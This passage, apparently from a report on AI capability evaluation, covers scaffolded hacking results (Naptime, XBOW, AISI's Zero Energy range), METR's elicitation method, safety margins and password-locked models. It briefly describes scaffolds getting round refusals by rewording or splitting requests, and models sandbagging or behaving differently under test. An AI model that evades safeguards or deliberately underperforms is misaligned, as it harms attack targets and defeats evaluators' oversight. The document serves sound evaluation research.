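The main argument against full curves is the amount of computation they require. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a complete evaluation of 107 tasks, each with five runs of up to 50 million tokens, or almost 27 billion tokens in all. They found that a statistical fit to 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens was enough to distinguish successive generations of models. But they also found that new models can complete new tasks that are hard to predict from such limited data. Long runs are therefore likely to be necessary to show which attacks a new model can complete, even if short runs can show that it is stronger than the last one.

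## What has scaffolding shown in tests of hacking, biology and AI research?

The case for testing with scaffolds is strongest in hacking, where an agent can quickly check whether an attempt worked and try again. Specialised scaffolds have multiplied some hacking scores. But a higher score matters to a release decision only if it changes somebody's judgement of the risk, and higher scores often have not.

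### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Some required a model to find and exploit memory errors in short programs. No model did well, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt hacking. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability-research team Project Zero, attributed much of the failure to the test. The model saw a program's whole source code and had to reply with a single string that would trigger the error. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that was almost right.

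Glazunov and Brand ran the same kind of test in Naptime, a scaffold that gives a model some of the tools a human researcher would use: a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. A separate component automatically checked every claimed success. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The table shows scores, out of 1, on the simpler category of memory error.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
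|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The headline claim was a twentyfold gain for GPT-4 Turbo, from the 0.05 that Meta had published to 1.00. This compares a single plain prompt with ten or more attempts in Naptime, so it mixes the effects of tools and repetition. Twenty attempts with the original prompt got GPT-4 Turbo only to 0.20. All of its successes were partial solutions worth half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected repetition alone to level off at about 0.5. One attempt in Naptime scored 0.71, which means that most of the gain came from the tools and feedback.

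On the harder category, scaffolding helped less than the headline scores suggest. Glazunov and Brand reported a new top score of 0.76, up from 0.24, but they had also added software that makes memory errors show up reliably as crashes. That change alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single plain prompt from 0.16 to 0.32. They then noticed that many of the problems had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. With that shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 after twenty plain attempts and 0.55 after twenty in Naptime. On a single attempt, the scores differed little, at 0.26 without Naptime and 0.32 with it.

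Naptime showed that the models could do more vulnerability research than Meta's tests had suggested, though its builders, Glazunov and Brand, called this work "rather basic". The results did not make the models look dangerous. Glazunov and Brand thought the tools needed substantial progress before they would affect a security researcher's daily work, because each test program was certain to contain a flaw that the agent could reach by typing an input, whereas much of the work in real software is finding where to look.

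Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, found a real flaw in a widely used open-source project that others had already tested heavily by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. The team's announcement, Google Project Zero's *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, called the results highly experimental and said that a fuzzer written for that target would probably be at least as effective.

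### What an attacker can gain for $36

Professionals had spent about a year on Naptime. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker could gain with little computing power and no expert help. (This Wei is not the lead author of the chain-of-thought study.) They used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, with an existing hacking scaffold, and limited themselves to eight hours on one data-centre chip, which costs less than $36. They assumed the attacker had no outside knowledge and no stronger model to consult.

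They tested the agent on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students and kept another 54 for practice. The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt. Within the $36 budget, the best strategy raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

In that strategy, the model read the record of what it had tried after each failure and rewrote the task prompt for the next attempt. This took one extra model call per attempt and beat plain repetition. More attempts and longer attempts also helped, with diminishing returns, although the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. Letting the model redesign its own workflow also produced better scaffolds, but progress was erratic and took a lot of compute, because the attacker has to score every new design on the practice tasks. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 33 of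 its own successful runs. This improved its results on new tasks, but longer training made its attempts more alike, so repeated attempts helped less.

The improvement of more than 40% is the most an attacker could expect under favourable conditions, because it compares one attempt by the original agent with several by the improved one. An attacker can make several attempts on a copy of a program on their own machine, but not on a live login page that locks the account after a few failures. There, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which Wei and colleagues found was a poor use of a small budget. The study is also small, with each test task worth almost three percentage points, and high-school exercises provide little evidence about attacks on a company.

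The study therefore gives no reason to call Qwen2.5-32B-Coder dangerous. But it does make a low score from a fixed agent less reassuring, because the improvements that used the fewest resources required no skill. According to Wei and colleagues' survey, Anthropic allowed up to 30 attempts per task when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI allowed 12 for o3 and o4-mini, but neither company refined the prompts between attempts.

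### XBOW's claim about GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model was about as good at hacking as its predecessor o3. GPT-5 could not solve any of OpenAI's simulated networks unaided, and OpenAI placed it below its threshold for high cyber risk. XBOW is a company that sells automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). Soon after the release, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported that GPT-5 was far more capable inside XBOW's system than OpenAI's tests had suggested.

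That system has tools designed for language models, a team of agents that specialise in different classes of flaw, and a coordinator that directs them. When GPT-5 replaced the system's combination of Anthropic and Google models, the pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. In a single run, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the flaws that the old agent had found, while the old agent found only 23% of those found by the GPT-5 agent. On live systems whose owners had invited testing, the GPT-5 agent broke into nearly twice as many targets as the old agent in the same time.

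These are a vendor's figures about its own product. Even if they are correct, they do not show that XBOW's scaffold doubled GPT-5's performance, because every comparison keeps the scaffold and changes the model. Measuring what the scaffold added would require running GPT-5 on the same tasks with and without it. OpenAI's tests can't provide this comparison because they used different tasks. The count of successes may also be a little high, because XBOW's validator, which checks each finding, wrongly accepted some of GPT-5's results for one class of flaw.

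Scaffolding may also change how models rank against each other. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 scored level with o3 or slightly below it. De Moor and Ziegler had got little out of o3 in their system, but GPT-5 became the best model they had used. They also found that the first reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones. An agent built on DeepSeek R1 once spent many minutes reasoning that a website had a certain flaw before sending the site any requests. If these observations are right, two models can tie in one scaffold and differ greatly in another. A developer who concludes from equal scores that a new model is no more dangerous than the last would then be relying on a result that may not hold in an attacker's system.

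OpenAI's risk rating did not depend on this alone, and de Moor and Ziegler wrote that they did not dispute the rating. OpenAI had warned that its results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability" because better scaffolding could raise them substantially. The warning was sound but of little use in deciding whether to release a model, because it did not include an estimate of how much higher the true capability might be.

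### Can a good system make up for a weaker model?

Companies that build scaffolded AI systems tend to emphasise the scaffolding. Intertek (2026) reports that in a pilot project on AI for cyber defence, the choice of model mattered less than the set-up around it. The best results came from custom arrangements, such as several AI systems checking one another's output or a model combined with traditional scanning software.

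GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime, a scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo to a perfect score. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model using Naptime has to request the right source code, write valid Python, run the program and report the result, and that smaller models rarely get all of this right in one attempt. A simpler scaffold would suit smaller models better but would be less flexible on real software.

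However, some of the apparent weakness of small models came from the evaluators' prompt, which didn't say that the task involved exploiting a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over twenty attempts. GPT-4 Turbo had inferred it without the added sentence.

A small model can therefore look as good as a large one if the system does the hard part for it by searching the code and picking out one suspicious function for the model to check. To claim that a small model matches a large one at finding vulnerabilities, a researcher needs to give both the same starting point and the same amount of code to search. The researcher also has to count false alarms, because a model that reports a flaw in every function will catch all the real ones.

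In recent tests, results have depended heavily on which model was used. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, on several collections of hacking tasks. The largest collection, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and Irregular sorts its tasks by predicted difficulty.

| Tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
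|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (long attack scenarios) | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks in evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber tasks and Sol solved 34. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which Irregular is reporting to the affected companies and projects. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

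To judge how much a new model would add to the danger, an evaluator needs to compare it with an older one. XBOW (2026) makes this comparison inside a specialised system. It reports that GPT-5.5 missed 75% fewer vulnerabilities than GPT-5, and 44% fewer than Claude Opus 4.6, on its benchmark of flaws in real applications. This is a vendor's claim, but it suggests that better models still improve results within an elaborate scaffold.

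### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest cyber range so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The Last Ones, its earlier range, had weak defences, and its designers had planted a route to the goal. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range has stronger security controls and no planted route.

AISI built it over five months with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no hints.

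| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault had cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

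The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. Even 78% would be remarkably high for a network in which the reviewers had found no way through.

The token limit mattered here as well. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. The limit of 50 million that AISI had used in earlier hacking tests would have stopped at least half of the runs early.

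#### What the models did not have to do

A misconfigured router made the range easier than AISI had intended. It let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting machine without first breaking into the outward-facing systems, though they still had no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The results therefore measure what the models can do once an attacker is inside the network. The next version of the range will test starting positions both outside and inside it.

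AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which makes sense in a capability test because refusals would hide what a model can do. Users of the public version, however, face those safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is hard to work out from the share of requests refused how often a whole attack would succeed. A long attack needs many replies, so frequent refusals could stop it, but a scaffold can reword a refused request or split it into harmless-looking pieces, as the GTG-1002 framework did.

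The network also had no security team to notice an intruder and respond, only automated protection on its machines. This is a large omission for an attack that takes 15 hours, and Irregular's results don't show that the Astra models have become better at staying hidden. Some standard Windows protections were off, the software had no updates from September 2026 or later, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

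Not all of these conditions make the test easier than real life. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

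#### A floor, and for which model

AISI describes its findings as a lower bound on what the models can do. Better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could all improve the results. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

The Astra models' success rate on this range is already at its maximum, but a better scaffold could make their attacks faster or cheaper, and it might get them through the range with the router fixed or past an active security team. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero is much less conclusive, because the published results don't rule out that a specialist scaffold could get it through Zero Energy. If one could, users would have had this ability for months before the test, since OpenAI had already released Sol by July 2026. Spending the next hundred hours of testing on Sol in two or three better scaffolds would be more informative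 than a thirteenth run of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Astra models also did some of the work that specialist scaffolds used to do. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Naptime's engineers had to decide in advance which tools a model would need. A model that builds its own tools needs less of this help, but it still needs a scaffold to run its commands and keep it working for 15 hours.

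#### Did the result change anyone's judgement?

NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that frontier models change "the risk calculus for all organisations". This made the NCSC's advice more urgent, although Haigh acknowledged that the measures he recommended were not new, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He advised treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He expected open-weight models, which users can run without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, to reach a comparable level during 2027.

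OpenAI had classed both Astra models as Critical in cybersecurity before AISI published. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In August OpenAI said it could not rule this out for Astra. The behaviour on Zero Energy supports the Critical classification, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports.

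A test with prompts alone could not have produced either judgement, because a model without tools cannot attack a network. This strongly supports including a scaffold in tests, but it is much weaker support for searching for the best one. The choice of model separated success from failure on Zero Energy, and the clearest published measurements of what a specialist scaffold adds to one model's hacking come from Naptime and from Wei and colleagues, both of which used models that are now far behind current ones.

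Reports of real attacks also suggest that scaffolds have had a more modest effect so far. The NCSC has recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, including some that used what it calls "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect models to ordinary hacking tools. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC found that these attacks exploited known kinds of weakness and gave the attackers no ability that ordinary criminals lacked. However, the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper. Evaluators who look only for new abilities could miss the added harm from familiar attacks that cost a few dollars and run all night.

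### Biology and chemistry

Chemists gave language models tools early. A tester for OpenAI's system card connected GPT-4 to chemical databases before the model's release, and two academic groups built fuller agents around it later in 2023. ChemCrow, by Andres Bran, Sam Cox and colleagues, combined GPT-4 with software for tasks such as planning a synthesis, and produced an insect repellent and three catalysts on a robotic platform. Coscientist, by Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and colleagues, searched the web, read equipment manuals and wrote code that made laboratory robots carry out well-known reactions.

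Both agents did things that GPT-4 could not do from a prompt alone. In ChemCrow's evaluation, human chemists could see which answers were wrong, but GPT-4, as a grader, could not distinguish clearly wrong answers from ChemCrow's better ones. A scaffold that relied on a grader like this to choose among twenty attempts would often choose badly. Hacking tests mostly avoid this grading problem.

An agent's abilities affected OpenAI's judgement of biological risk in July 2025, when the company launched ChatGPT agent, which gave a model a browser and a command line. OpenAI treated it as its first release with High capability in biology and chemistry. It described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had also trained the underlying model to work as an agent, so the decision can't be attributed to the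 scaffold alone.

Laboratory work limits what software can add, partly because it takes time. An agent that needs fifty rounds of trial and error can finish the checks in less than an hour if each takes a minute, as it may in hacking. If each takes three days, because cells have to grow or a sample has to be sent away for analysis, the checks take five months, and a larger token budget does not shorten the wait. Robots can do some of the manual work, but an attacker has to get access to them, and they do not speed up the biology.

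The other limits are materials, equipment and practical skill. An agent with good biological software may produce a better design or find an error in a plan, but a novice may get stuck at a later stage, where the agent can only give advice. An evaluator therefore has to test both the agent and people doing practical work to find out whether a higher score on computer-based biology tasks means more danger.

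### AI research

AI models that do AI research could speed up the development of more capable models faster than people can supervise it. Much of this research is programming with a measurable result, which suits scaffolds well. In 2024 OpenAI's MLE-bench tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models. OpenAI ran GPT-4o in three open-source scaffolds. GPT-4o achieved medal-level scores in under 1% of the competitions with the weakest scaffold, about 4% with the next and nearly 9% with the best, which was designed for such competitions. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger o1-preview in that scaffold raised the figure to about 17%.

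Changing the scaffold thus changed the result about tenfold, while using the better model roughly doubled it. An evaluator with only the weakest scaffold would have reported that GPT-4o could hardly do the work. But winning medals in 9% of the competitions did not show that the model could accelerate a laboratory's research, so a better scaffold corrected the measurement without necessarily changing the assessment of risk. The strong results Gundlach and colleagues found for Claude models in Claude Code also came from a task with a definite result to reproduce.

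Open-ended research lacks such a target. Someone has to choose a question, decide whether a surprising result is real and give up on ideas that aren't working. The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied often gathered evidence and then ignored it, and more scaffolding helped least on tasks that were mainly interpretation. If a person makes these decisions during a test, the result measures the person and the agent together. Evaluators can allow such help, since a real research team would provide it, but they have to record every intervention. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether an agent that produced a finished paper can do research itself or depended on a person to reject its bad ideas.

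## How does an evaluator push a model to its limits, and when is that enough?

METR's March 2024 guidelines set out a procedure for elicitation. The goal is a score that reflects what people could get from the model with a plausible amount of further work, without the evaluator doing all of that work. METR gives three reasons for not testing a model as it comes. Somebody may steal the model and fine-tune it. Users of a widely released model will try many prompts and tools. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer has trained the model to fail the test's particular tasks while leaving most of the ability intact.

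### METR's procedure

The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal, then putting it in the best scaffold available. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands and see the output, and continue when a task exceeds its context window. If there are several versions of the model or the scaffold, the evaluator uses the one that scores highest.

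The evaluator also needs two sets of tasks: a development set to practise on and a test set to hold back for the final measurement. On the development set, the evaluator reads the failed runs, works out the most important causes and tries to remove them. METR sorts failures into three types:

- A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and one simple fix works for almost any task. Examples are a crashed tool, a refusal, or an agent that waits for approval from a user who isn't there.
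- A real failure has no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a technical concept or lose track of its goal.
- A trade-off has an easy fix that could do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but if the evaluator tells it to check less, it will make more mistakes on others.

An evaluator can stop working on the development set after dealing with every spurious failure and every major type of failure. They can also stop if they have dealt with the five most important causes of failure and new ones keep appearing.

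On the test set, the evaluator still corrects spurious failures, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, by continuing from the point where the run went wrong, or by counting the run as a success. The evaluator leaves real failures uncorrected. The evaluator can either correct trade-offs on the test set too, or make a reasonable attempt to correct them on the development set and accept whatever failures remain. These rules stop the evaluator from solving the tasks for the model, while keeping faults in the evaluator's own software from counting as the model's failures.

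METR lists warning signs to look for afterwards. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, the task may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, while successes on very hard ones may be lucky guesses. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluator has fitted the scaffold too closely to the practice tasks. METR treats a drop in the score after the evaluator excludes or repeats some runs as evidence of gaming, since reruns are meant to correct underestimates.

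In the final report, the evaluators explain the agent's failure in each run that scored below full marks, so that a third party can check the explanations against the transcripts. They also state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough.

METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three types of failure behave as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

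### Ten failed runs

Suppose an agent attempts 20 test tasks once each and succeeds at ten, for a score of 50%. The evaluator reads the transcripts of the ten failures and sorts them.

| Run | What went wrong | Type | What the evaluator does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bug cut off the end of the instructions | Spurious | Fixes the bug and reruns | Success |
| 2 | The model refused to attempt the attack | Spurious | Reruns with a version trained not to refuse | Success |
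| 3 | The agent submitted an unchecked answer with most of its tokens left | Spurious | Adds a reminder to check and reruns | Success |
| 4 | The agent stopped to ask for approval | Spurious | Adds an instruction to continue and reruns | Failure: the model misunderstands the encryption |
| 5 | The grading program rejected a correct answer | Spurious | Counts it as a success | Success |
| 6 | The browser tool could not display one unusual website | Trade-off | Depends on the rule chosen | Failure or success |
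| 7 | Careful checking used up the tokens | Trade-off | Depends on the rule chosen | Failure or success |
| 8 | The model misunderstood a network protocol | Real | Nothing | Failure |
| 9 | The model overlooked a password it had found earlier | Real | Nothing | Failure |
| 10 | The model lacked specialist knowledge of the hardware | Real | Nothing | Failure |

Four of the spurious failures become successes, which raises the score to 14 out of 20, or 70%. If the evaluator also corrects the two trade-offs and both reruns succeed, the score rises to 80%. The model has not changed, so a report that gave only the original 50% would have understated its capability by at least 20 points.

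Counting spurious failures as successes without rerunning them can inflate a score. In run 4, the agent's request for approval hid a real weakness, so counting the run as a success would have added five undeserved points. This probably happens often. METR was still sorting failures this way when it tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and one of its researchers estimated from work on earlier models that only about half of the problems it classed as spurious could be fixed with a little effort.

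Run 9 shows the opposite danger. METR lists trouble using earlier information among the real failures, but a scaffold with better notes might fix it, as better memory settings helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

Whether a failure counts as real therefore depends partly on what the evaluator knows how to fix. METR counts a failure as real if only a sophisticated and laborious scaffold would remove it. The test score estimates what moderate effort would achieve, and a determined group may put in more.

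METR kept parts of this approach in its more recent time-horizon work, tuning scaffolds to particular models and checking that its token limits were high enough. Meanwhile, developers have made more use of training. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that leading companies use reinforcement learning to estimate dangerous capabilities before release. In this method, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score.

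### Has the evaluator stopped too soon?

One sign that the work is finished is that further changes to the scaffold no longer raise the development score. Suppose four rounds of changes move the score from 30% to 42%, 47%, 48% and 48%. Another round of the same kind will probably add little. The evaluator needs to check the token budget separately, because a new scaffold may not help if the budget is too small for it.

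But a score can also level off because the team has run out of ideas, so METR suggests having a second team try to beat the result.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tried this in public. In March 2025 it invited teams to enter their agents in a hacking contest against humans. The contest had 20 capture-the-flag tasks, lasted 48 hours and offered $7,500 in prizes. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that three of the five outside agents solved 19 tasks, one solved 18 and one solved 14. Palisade also entered two agents of its own. A scaffold it had built and used to set the contest's difficulty solved 14 tasks, while Claude Code with a prompt about such contests solved 19.

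If Palisade had relied on its own scaffold, it would have reported a success rate of 70% instead of 95%. It could have discovered this without outside teams, because an ordinary commercial product did as well as any of them. One outside team spent about 500 hours on its agent and another spent 17, but both solved 19 of the 20 tasks, so the contest was too easy to show whether the extra hours had produced a better agent.

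A harder contest a week later separated the agents more clearly. The best outside agent solved 20 of 62 tasks, while Palisade's three solved five, three and two. Palisade's scaffolds could not interact properly with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the tasks required. METR would call that a spurious failure, but it doesn't fully explain the gap, because Palisade's agents also failed most of the roughly 20 remaining tasks. Someone who had seen only Palisade's results would have put the agents' ability at a quarter of what another team achieved.

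These contests compared whole agents, so the differences may not come from the scaffolds alone. Petrov and Volkov give an example where the model stayed the same. Published work had reported that GPT-4o solved up to 40% of InterCode-CTF, a collection of hacking exercises. After five weeks of elicitation, a Palisade team raised that to 92%.

Petrov and Volkov propose paying bounties for better results, and they stress how cheap the first contest was. Its $7,500 budget covered only prizes, and 500 hours of skilled engineering would cost far more. The teams most likely to beat an evaluator may not enter. Palisade invited nine start-ups that work on AI for hacking, and none accepted, although another company came forward on its own. A public contest is also unsuitable for an unreleased model or for tasks that contain dangerous biological information. Those cases require a small vetted group of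 outsiders, and if they have only a few days, their failure to improve the score is weaker evidence that the evaluator reached the model's limits.

A simpler option for a developer that wants to keep its scaffold secret is to also run its model in the best public scaffold and show that its own scaffold performs at least as well.

None of these checks rules out a large improvement later. A footnote to METR's guidelines says that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week, and that evaluators making the declaration need only vouch that no known method would predictably do so. This is a reasonable standard for honest work, but a weak basis for releasing a popular model, whose users will soon have tried many more than 100 strategies. The evaluator has to allow for a large later improvement with a safety margin.

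### How large should the safety margin be?

A safety margin allows for improvements that the developer or others may make before the next test. To estimate how large it should be, METR (2024) measured how much the agents it could build from GPT-4 had improved through work done after the initial training. It tested the agents on 195 programming, research and reasoning tasks, separate from those it had used to develop them, and gave each run 500,000 tokens.

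In METR's basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded at 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, reached 30% in the same scaffold. METR then improved the scaffold by adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best one. With these changes, the score rose to 38%.

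OpenAI's training thus added about three times as much as METR's own work, and about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically better once a developer has competently trained the model to act as one. It was easy to make an agent worse, as two public scaffolds, Auto-GPT and a version of ReAct, scored noticeably lower than METR's basic one with the same model.

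The eight-point gain is a poor guide to the margin an evaluator should add. It was not statistically significant, so its margin of error was at least eight points in either direction, and a true gain of 16 points would also fit the data. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous to release if it scores 50% on some test, and its evaluators measure 40%. Adding 8 points leaves the model below the threshold at 48%, but adding 16 puts it above at 56%.

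METR says its estimates could be too high because it chose tasks that its agents completed some of the time, which tends to exaggerate differences, and because it spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model. It says they could also be too low because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service, and because the tasks were not especially dangerous. Developers have probably put less work into improving their models on dangerous tasks than on ordinary ones, so there may be more room for easy gains on dangerous tasks.

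The right margin also depends on how good the evaluator's scaffold already is. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public scaffold scored far higher than a deliberately simple one, whereas METR's scaffolds later performed about as well as Claude Code and Codex. A developer that tests with a rough scaffold can compensate with a large margin, but it then has to treat some harmless models as dangerous. Better elicitation makes this happen less often.

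### What does a failure to elicit prove?

One success proves that a model can do a task in some set-up, but a hundred failures prove only that those attempts failed. What an evaluator can infer from the failures depends on the danger in question. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation that often involve the same techniques.

"Human-bounding" elicitation aims to find the most that people could get from the model by scaffolding or fine-tuning it. The evaluators stand in for the attackers, so the method's reliability depends mainly on which group has more skill and labour. Redwood Research gives the example of using 100 full-time contractors to represent lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled, so if they can't get the model to do something, the terrorists probably can't either. The contractors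 have less skill and labour than all the people who build open-source scaffolds, but both they and the terrorists can use whatever those people publish.

That comparison is less reassuring when it comes to other attackers, such as a state-sponsored group, which may have as many people as the evaluators, more time, and techniques it doesn't publish. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says evaluators may still be able to justify their elicitation as adequate for misuse if they have advantages the public lacks. For example, they could test a version without refusal training and fine-tune it, while the public gets only a monitored API. Releasing the weights removes the second advantage, because anyone can then fine-tune the model.

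"Generalisation-bounding" elicitation aims to find the most a model might do by itself when real inputs differ from test inputs. A model might do badly at a hacking exercise that looks like an exam but much better on a company's network. Hiring more contractors doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how the model behaves in situations they haven't reproduced. Barnett and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. When the concern is a model that acts autonomously, they argue, evaluators can't compare themselves with human attackers and have to get close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way for evaluators to justify a claim to have done so.

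A model can behave differently in testing than in deployment without any intent to deceive. Redwood Research mentions models that are averse to harmful tasks and models that imitate what a human would do, even when another approach would suit them better. In one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an evaluator who taught an agent to work like an expert could make it perform worse.

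The argument for testing with scaffolds starts from what users will build, so it is mostly about human-bounding elicitation, where it is stronger. A good scaffold can also bring the test closer to real conditions, but it can't show how the model would behave in conditions nobody has tried.

### What fine-tuning finds that prompting misses

Fine-tuning may reveal an ability that no prompt has brought out. This is hard to study because researchers rarely know what hidden abilities a model has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password.

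Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to recover an ability locked behind a password. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote code as badly as a model about a seventh of its size unless the prompt contained the password. A handful of correct solutions restored most of its ability, and for tasks with long answers a single example was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries less information than a page of code. Training on one kind of problem frequently restored performance on others too, even when each had its own password.

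The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on solutions from a mediocre model, it outperformed the mediocre model but often remained well short of its full ability, however many solutions they used. They pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3's dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, which weakens the conclusions from that test. The same problem will arise for any model that is better at the dangerous task than the people or models that write the examples.

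Reinforcement learning needs only a way to tell good answers from bad ones, not example answers. It often worked, but the locked model had to get some answers right to begin with. On mathematics, the locked model imitated a weak model that was almost always wrong, so training had too few correct answers to reinforce.

Greenblatt and colleagues state that fine-tuning doesn't measure what a model gains from tools or scaffolds. Fine-tuning may teach a model to use a debugger well, but evaluators still have to supply the debugger to find out what the model does with it. Fine-tuning and scaffolding therefore address different gaps in an evaluation, and a test of a model whose weights may become public should include both.

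It is uncertain how far these results apply to real models, because the lock was artificial and fairly shallow, and unlocking took two to four times as many examples in small models trained with it from the start. METR recommended using password-locked models to check its whole procedure. If the evaluators have done their work well, a locked model should get the same final score as an unlocked one.

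### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse than it can, for instance because it has inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions. A scaffold can't fix this by itself. Notes, tools and feedback help a model that is trying to succeed, but a sandbagging model can misuse the tools and ignore the feedback. If it is given 20 attempts, it may deliberately fail all of them. To get a better result, the evaluator has to change the model's behaviour, which usually means changing its parameters.

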